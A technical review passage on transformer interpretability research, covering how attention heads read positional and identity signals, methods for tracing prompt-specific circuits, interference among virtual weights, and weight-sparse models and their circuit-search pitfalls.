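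Retrieval by position is less reliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of 20 linked items such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from another prompt. They designed the prompts so that retrieving by position would give one answer, retrieving by the word in the question another, and following a direct pointer to the answer a third.

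Position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest were items near the indicated position. The other two mechanisms compensated for this imprecision. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a formula combining all three mechanisms predicted the model's choices with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every item was equally likely.

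The blur resembles the small regions for middle items in GPT-2 small. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, so their results don't show whether a small subspace limits the position signal. The balance could also depend on how a model encodes position, which is the subject of *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026).

The closest parallel at the level of subspaces comes from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B with prompts that pair nine objects with nine boxes. For each head that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, they averaged the product of query and key in two situations and subtracted:

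$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{same place in the list}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{different place}\big].$$

Whatever both situations have in common cancels out, so the singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions in which queries and keys match by order. Each head usually had only two or three of these directions, out of 128 dimensions. A similar comparison for object identity gave nine or ten.

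The researchers then took the keys of the correct box and a randomly chosen box, and swapped the parts that lay in one of these subspaces. Swapping either the order part or the identity part moved some of the head's attention to the other box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The order directions also worked for objects that the researchers had not used to find them.

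Order therefore takes up only a few dimensions in these heads, much as it does in GPT-2 small's inhibition channel, but the larger models combine it with a broader signal about identity. Lee and colleagues edited keys inside the reading heads, so their experiment tests how the heads use the signal but doesn't identify which earlier components write it to the residual stream.

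## Which channels does a model use on a particular prompt?

Finding which earlier components supply the signal a head reads on a particular prompt requires both the weights and what those components wrote on that prompt. A component's contribution to the head is the virtual weight between them multiplied by the amount the component writes, and that amount changes between prompts.

In the four-number stream, reader C, (2, 1, 0, 0), is closely aligned with $w$ (cosine 0.95) and weakly aligned with (1, −1, 0, 0) (cosine 0.32). Suppose writer 1 writes nothing on some prompt, while another component writes 20 units of (1, −1, 0, 0). C then receives 0 from writer 1, the better-aligned writer, and 20 from the other component. A map computed from weights, like Wang's, would rank writer 1 higher.

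When the model runs on a prompt, almost every connection carries something, so it is hard to tell which contributions matter. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most heads in GPT-2 small write at least a little into the query or key subspace of any later head.

### Splitting one attention score

Their solution starts from the singular value decomposition of the later head's QK matrix, $W_{QK} = \sum_k s_k a_k b_k^{\top}$. Leaving aside biases and normalization, the score for one pair of positions becomes a sum of 64 numbers:

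$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\,(a_k^{\top} x_i)(b_k^{\top} x_j).$$

A few of these terms are usually large and positive, and the rest are small, with mixed signs. Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. If a head had six terms, 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would be noise because they add up to −1. The method would keep the directions for the first two, which add up to 15, close to the full score of 14.

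On 256 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, the rule typically kept 20 or fewer of the 64 directions, and often just two or three. It kept similarly few on short extracts of ordinary text. The rule did not simply keep the directions with the largest gains. Inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used about six directions, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected of a head that checks whether two tokens are identical.

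Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one direction. It uses this direction to find the previous position, so the result doesn't conflict with the evidence that the head's output to induction heads is spread over many directions.

The researchers next identified which earlier heads wrote along the chosen directions. They projected each earlier head's output onto these directions, weighted the results by the square root of each gain, and kept the smallest group of heads that supplied at least 70% of the total. They then repeated the procedure for each head in that group that gave more than half its attention to a single token other than the first.

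Choosing directions first makes a large difference. With all 64 directions, many heads seemed to contribute to name mover 9.9 at the last token, and the known inhibition heads didn't stand out. With only the chosen directions, head 8.6 was clearly the largest contributor, and 7.3 and 7.9 also appeared. The trace matches the published circuit less closely when the whole circuit is compared. About half the heads in a filtered version of the trace belong to the published circuit, and these make up 69% of the circuit's heads.

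As a check, the researchers subtracted the chosen part of an earlier head's output, either from the stream itself or only from one later head's input. This lowered the model's preference for the right name in almost every case they tested. Adding the same part a second time raised it. The edits were tiny. When the researchers changed one head's input, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the change was generally above 0.999. The controls used the same number of other singular directions from the same head. These controls are fairly weak, since the method had already classed those directions as noise.

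### Allowing for the other tokens

A contribution to the attended token's score has no effect on attention if it raises every other score by the same amount. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore split up "relative attention" instead of the score itself. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines it as the attended token's score minus the average score of the others. This is still linear in the scores, so it can be divided exactly among directions and writers. But the same average can come from one high score or many lower ones, and the softmax treats those cases differently.

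Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work with the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, has five steps:

1. Pick a head and a pair of tokens it links strongly on one prompt.
2. Write the stream at the attending token as a sum of upstream outputs, from the embeddings, earlier heads and earlier MLPs.
3. Project each output onto each query-side singular direction of the head. Every combination of a component and a direction is one candidate signal.
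4. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight. The method scales all the scores up from zero to their real values and accumulates each candidate's effect along the way, a technique known as integrated gradients.
5. Remove candidates in order, largest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

The researchers then do the same on the key side, where they remove each candidate at every position the head could attend to. In their IOI experiments, the threshold for a token that can attend to $n$ positions is $2.5/n$, or two and a half times an equal share.

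Suppose a head chooses among five tokens, so that the threshold is 0.5, and there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Added to the attended token's score | Added to each other score | Estimated effect on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head P, direction 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.37 |
| MLP M, direction 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Head P, direction 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Head Q, direction 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The attended token scores 9 and the others score 5 each, which gives it an attention weight of 0.93. Removing the first candidate lowers the weight to 0.65, and then removing the second lowers it to 0.29, so the method stops there and reports two signals. Head Q contributes the most to the attended token's score but is irrelevant to the choice.

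In rotary models, ACC++ applies the rotation to the stream vectors, so it has to decompose only one QK matrix per head instead of one for each distance. The drawback is that a given singular direction then corresponds to a different stream direction at each position.

### How many directions, and how many connections

Franco and colleagues traced IOI and two other tasks, one about choosing a larger number and one about gendered pronouns, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B (which they left out of the number task). Most signals used a single singular direction. The graphs were also much smaller than those from the 2025 method. On IOI, the averages per prompt were:

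| Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The number of directions is small partly because of the stopping rule. The method stops once the attention weight drops below the threshold, so it may never count a weaker second direction that also supported the attention. A lower threshold gives larger graphs. The result is best read as a set of signals that the head's attention needed, given everything else in the stream, rather than a full list of what it received.

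The signals matter for attention by construction. To see whether the signals also matter for the model's answer, the researchers repeated the earlier kind of test. Removing or boosting signals often changed performance on IOI, and random signals had much weaker effects.

The graphs have two important gaps. They explain where heads attend, through queries and keys, but they don't trace what reaches a head's values, so they omit V-composition. They also stop at any MLP that supplies a signal, because the method can't show what made the MLP produce it. Attribution graphs handle MLPs by replacing them with learned features, and a 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread extended these graphs to attention.

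### One task, several circuits

Most earlier work on IOI averaged over many prompts and described one circuit. Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 prompts separately, covering 15 wordings and both orders of the names. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of combinations of connection and direction that appear in both by the number that appear in either.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the repeated name came first or second. In Pythia-160M they grouped by wording instead, and in Gemma-2 2B neither grouping was clear. The groups were easier to separate when the comparison included directions as well as components. Two prompts can therefore use much the same heads even though different signals pass between those heads.

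Name mover 9.9 is the clearest case. It appears in GPT-2 small's typical circuit for both name orders, but the signals entering its queries for one order have a negative cosine similarity with those for the other. Some of this difference may come from the inhibition channel, whose sign depends on which name to avoid. A reversed sign can't explain all of it, because the reversal should also appear in the keys, where the similarity was close to zero.

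The researchers also had language models label the signals. When the right name came second, four heads marked it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the last token. When the right name came first, the labels were vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". These labels are tentative. In the large-scale version of the test, a second model judged whether each label fitted the texts where its signal was strongest better than it fitted random texts. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals passed, compared with 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The judge's median accuracy was between 60% and 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

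Results were similar on a multilingual version of the task, where mGPT used mostly the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

Singular directions may line up with meaningful features because training favors QK matrices built from the vectors a head needs to link. For one such pair, the rank-one matrix of a given norm that links them most strongly is their outer product. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives further theoretical and experimental support for this alignment where a model represents features linearly. The argument works best when the vectors a head must recognize are nearly orthogonal. If they overlap a lot, one feature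 will be spread over several singular directions.

### Naming the contents of a query

A second approach begins with what a researcher expects the model to represent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each IOI prompt by three attributes: the name that appears once (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of them comes first (Pos). They then built a dictionary with one vector for each value of each attribute. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", a head's query would be approximately

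$$q \approx \bar{q} + u_{\text{IO = Mary}} + u_{\text{S = John}} + u_{\text{Pos = IO first}},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average query. One can do the same for keys and for other activations in the circuit. To edit the query, one swaps a vector, for example replacing the one for "John" with the one for another name.

These dictionaries approximated the activations well and gave good control over the model's behaviour. Many places in the circuit held both the repeated name and the position, which fits the mixture Wang and colleagues found in the inhibition heads' output. The queries of name mover 10.0 held all three attributes, including the correct name, probably because the name movers in layer 9 had already copied it to the last token.

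Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary from activations without labels, gave less control over the model than the labelled dictionary did. When two attributes were both relevant, they tended to learn only the one with the slightly larger magnitude, and they split the two-valued position attribute into many features that were hard to interpret. The labelled dictionary avoids these problems because its attributes are chosen in advance, but this means it can't find an attribute nobody thought of. It also shows what a query contains but not which component wrote it.

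### About seventy dimensions in Llama-3-8B

In larger models, most of the evidence concerns the whole stream at one layer. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts with twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and a new case to complete. They also made corrupted versions whose examples no longer followed a consistent relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. They then copied part of the stream at the last token from the intact prompt into the corrupted one, at layer 30 of 32.

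| What they copied | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| The chosen subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole stream | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

With the intact prompt, accuracy was 66.0%. In a related test, the researchers copied in part of the stream from a prompt about a different relation to try to make the model follow that relation. This worked 58.8% of the time with the chosen subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, and 3.3% with one fitted to an unrelated task. Without any copying, the model followed the different relation 2.5% of the time. The general pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B and for a translation task.

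These large effects come from under 2% of the dimensions, though the rest of the stream also contributes. Copying the rest alone restored nothing, but copying it together with the 73 dimensions raised the restored share from 78.8% to 98.1%.

The subspace may also carry the answer rather than the task. Tang and colleagues chose its directions by how strongly they varied with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers. By layer 30, the intact run has probably computed an answer to the same question, so the patch would copy that answer across. Copying had almost no effect before layer 15 and worked well only after layer 21, which is consistent with either interpretation. A fairer test would copy the subspace from a different question about the same relation, such as the capital of another country. If the model then named the capital of the country in its own prompt instead of the answer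 to the other question, the subspace would have to contain the relation.

Two other studies look for low-dimensional structure without fitting it to answer tokens. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) intervenes on Llama-3.1 70B in four tasks, including antonyms and capitals, using subspaces based on what activations have in common across contexts. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components account for 40–90% of the variation in the residual streams of six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. The second result is weak evidence about communication because the analysis pools all layers and tokens, so differences between early and late layers count as variation, and because a direction can vary a great deal without any component reading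 it.

Tang and colleagues' patch covers all earlier writers and all later readers at once, so even if their subspace does carry the relation, the experiment doesn't identify a channel between two components. The 73 dimensions could hold one broad signal from a few heads or dozens of narrow ones from different writers, each with its own reader. Tang and colleagues say their results don't recover a full circuit. To find the writer-reader pairs, one would have to split the change in the subspace by writer, as ACC++ does for a single head's attention, and then send each part to one reader at a time.

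## Why do some virtual weights between features do nothing useful?

A virtual weight gives the direct effect one unit would have on another, whether or not the model ever uses it. Many virtual weights between interpretable units are irrelevant to the model's behaviour, and some make its predictions worse. Researchers call both kinds interference weights. They are a particular problem when the units are learned features, because a model can have far more features than its residual stream has dimensions.

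### From neurons to features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so even a large virtual weight between two neurons can be hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore study learned features instead of neurons. Sparse autoencoders can find features in an MLP's input and output, but the MLP's nonlinear function lies between them, so no fixed weight connects an input feature to an output feature.

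A transcoder avoids this problem. It is a wide layer that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. Each unit is a feature. It takes the dot product of the stream with an encoder vector $e$, applies a threshold, and writes a multiple of a decoder vector $d$. The virtual weight from feature $s$ to a feature $t$ in a later layer is then

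$$V_{st} = e_t^{\top} d_s ,$$

the same formula as for two neurons.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a smaller 18-layer research model. A cross-layer feature reads the stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for each MLP output from that layer onwards, so $d_s$ becomes the sum of the vectors the feature writes before $t$ reads. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token. When this transcoder replaced the model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts, so the virtual weights describe an imperfect copy of the model.

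Whether neurons need replacing is also debatable. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features.

### Too many features for the space

Suppose a network should pass $n$ features through a $d$-dimensional stream without any feature affecting another. If the network writes and reads each feature along the same direction, and these unit-length directions are the columns of $W$, the virtual weights are $U = W^{\top}W$. Ideally, $U$ would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

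That is impossible when $n$ is larger than $d$. The diagonal entries add up to $n$, so the eigenvalues of $U$ also add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares, which equals the sum of all squared entries of $U$, is therefore at least $n^2/d$. The diagonal accounts for only $n$ of this, so the squares of the other entries average at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)} .$$

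For three features in a plane, the minimum is 1/4. The best arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, which gives every pair a virtual weight of −0.5. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the unwanted weights have a typical size of at least 0.2. Training can move these weights to pairs where they do little harm, but it can't remove them all.

A network can tolerate them because of its nonlinear functions. When one of the three features is active at strength 1, the other two each receive −0.5, and a function that turns negative values into zero removes this. A negative bias can also remove small positive readings, as long as few features are active at once.

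Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained such a network with 100 features, 20 dimensions and each feature active 2% of the time. They consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a trained weight and its ideal value. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. If a weight should be 1 and training gives 0.8, it contains −0.2 of interference by the first definition but counts as a useful weight by the second.

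When they trained two networks from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. They then built a harder case, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated connections between them. There the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models, so no cutoff on size could separate them. (The researchers describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in it.)

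### Which features are ever active together?

Nobody knows the ideal weights of a real language model, and 10 million features form about 50 trillion pairs, too many to remove one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore looked at which features are active on the same tokens. If two features are never active together, a positive virtual weight between them probably never affects the model.

They took 1,000 features involved in addition and checked all their connections on about 150 million tokens. In many of the groups of smallest weights, fewer than 10% joined features that were ever active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never were. A larger sample of text might show some of these connections in use. (The 2026 paper by Turner, Wu and Batson attributes this result to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original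 appendix gives it for the 18-layer model.)

To filter out such connections, they multiplied each virtual weight by statistics from real text. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and the target, the expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted version (TWERA) are

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij} .$$

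ERA averages the source's contribution over all tokens, counting it as zero where the target is inactive. TWERA averages it with more weight on tokens where the target is more active. Suppose a source is active on 1% of tokens and all activations are 0 or 1:

| Target | Virtual weight | Target active on | Both active on | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1% of tokens | 0% | 0 | 0 |
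| B | 0.5 | 1% of tokens | 1% | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 10% of tokens | 1% | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Target A has the largest virtual weight but scores zero on both measures. TWERA ranks B above C because the source is active whenever B is active, but only a tenth of the time that C is active.

In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these connections and kept sensible ones, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

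Both measures give an important inhibitory connection a score of zero if the source reliably silences its target, because the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues also found very high TWERA scores for some tiny virtual weights, so the activation statistics can determine the ranking almost by themselves. Neither measure includes effects that pass through attention.

Restricting the set of features also helps. Among the 2,931 features most involved in two-digit addition, most connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were connected to features for answers ending in 5.

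### Measuring what each weight does

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* directly measures how virtual weights affect the model's output. Turner, Wu and Batson could do this because the one-layer model they expanded into 331 million virtual weights is small.

For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit raises "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Other parts of the model outweigh this effect. Turner, Wu and Batson see no reason why this weight would be large if the virtual weights had been free to train independently.

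They measure two properties. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source to the logit of token $j$, the estimate is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

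where $s$ is the source's activation and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives token $j$. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when the model considers the token almost impossible. For example, with $s = 1$, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of 0.026, about 13,000 times as much.

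Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove the weight. It is positive for useful weights and negative for harmful ones. For the same kind of weight, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j\text{ is correct})\Big].$$

If $w$ is positive, the first term is negative whenever the source is active, because removing the weight moves probability from $j$ to the other tokens. The second term can offset this only where $j$ is the correct next token. "utions" is never the correct next token after "IN", so that weight is harmful whenever it has an effect.

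However, its effectiveness is only about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "T" first and "E" second.

### Why size is a poor guide

The size of a virtual weight doesn't reflect how active its source is or whether its target is ever a plausible prediction. Among the weights from "IN" to the logits, the median weight is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is about 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Most of these weights therefore have almost no effect on the output, even though they are fairly large.

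Large weights can also cancel. One feature is active almost only on newline tokens in code, but its largest positive virtual weights come from position embeddings. Position information also reaches it through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. The feature's signal comes from tokens such as "public" that attention brings in. Spaces and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts, but their own strong negative weights keep the feature inactive there. These negative weights stood out on the measures of effectiveness and helpfulness, while a list of the largest positive weights would have been misleading.

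Large weights are sometimes useful. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text raise the tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, the largest weights raise tokens in Arabic script.

Effectiveness only partly separates helpful weights from harmful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, those with moderate effectiveness included both kinds, and only the most effective were consistently helpful. In each of the six families of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

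### How many weights can one remove?

Turner, Wu and Batson removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model's loss was 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

This worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. But even the removal in the last row leaves about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing 99% would bring the count down to roughly that of the original model, but by then the model performs much worse.

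A better ranking might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness. That figure alone is weak evidence, because measurement noise around zero would make about half of the weights look helpful. However, when the researchers counted only weights whose confidence intervals excluded zero, tens of percent were still helpful, which implies that the whole model has tens of millions of helpful weights.

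Most virtual weights contribute very little. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.4% account for 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. If one could find that 2.4%, about 8 million weights would remain. However, the estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing millions together could do much more damage.

They conclude that the model probably needs different units. Suppose it has learned that any of 500 French word endings can precede any of 500 French words. With tokens as the units, this rule takes 250,000 weights. Adding one unit for "French" reduces that to 1,000. Filtering out interference can't achieve this reduction, because nearly all of the 250,000 weights are helpful.

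The transcoder could also be better, since some of its features still respond to several unrelated things. But imperfect features can't explain the weight from "IN" to "utions", because that weight connects two tokens directly.

### Training with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model with few nonzero weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. At each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

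Each neuron in these models reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would fill in most of the zeros in the weights, so the coordinates have a special role. Leo Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that if we treat the neurons and stream coordinates as the features, the connections between them are sparse and include no interference weights.

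The researchers found the circuit for each task by searching for the smallest set of parts that could still perform the task with every other part frozen at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with similar overall loss.

One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

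Another circuit decides whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models. So they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This is an early result from a four-layer model.

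### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and found that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search could also produce a circuit for a task the model had never learned, which was to predict "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. This circuit had about 30 parts and was over 95% accurate, while the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" had about ten parts.

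Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In one, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the sentence, because the search had removed everything that computed its queries and keys. The circuit still worked because the remaining values were large only at names.

Drori searched for circuits that choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. A circuit could succeed on these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The clearest test used new prompts in which both names had the same gender. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on these, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

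These results are a strong reason not to judge a circuit by its size and accuracy alone. The fault lies in the search for circuits, so the results don't show that sparse training fails. Drori also set the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove one MLP weight at a time rather than searching for circuits. They have a language model write a short rule for where the removal matters, then restore the weight only at the tokens that fit the rule. For the rule to pass, restoring the weight at those tokens must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. The rule must also cover no more than half of all tokens and work reliably on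 new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that passes the test. It helps partly because single weights in the sparse models more often have large effects, which are easier to describe.

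### Sparse connections between features

Another approach keeps the original dense model and makes the connections in its transcoder sparse. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) trained a mask that sets most virtual weights between features to zero. Each feature then depends on a limited set of earlier features. The remaining weights can be negative, so the mask can keep inhibitory connections that TWERA misses.

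In Pythia-70M, features with a median of about 100 connections often looked interpretable, and so did their connections. But Drori doubted that the connections were more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders. Many features never became active, and reconstruction was poor. A feature that should depend on "animal" might need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and so on, a problem Turner, Wu and Batson also had with tokens. The mask needs an entry for every pair of features, so memory use grows with the square of the number of features.

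A sparse transcoder could also compute the right output in the wrong way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical network whose true steps are known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same output. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case of this. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of features reinforcing one another, while the cross-layer version moved them all into the first layer.

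### Decomposing the parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues object that transcoders approximate a layer with a different kind of function, which makes it hard to relate features to the model's own weights or to know which weights to change to get a particular effect. Their own rank-one pieces avoid this problem because they add up to the original weight matrices.

It also guards against the kind of failure Drori found, where a search that removes many parts at once can choose parts whose effects cancel and so reach the right answer by accident. Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces so that the model's output stays nearly the same even when they remove unneeded pieces in the most damaging combinations they can find. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and less likely to split one concept into many. The researchers also used them to edit by hand how the model predicts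 emotions.

But this method doesn't remove interference weights. The pieces share the same stream, so they also have virtual weights between them, and Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference in those weights.
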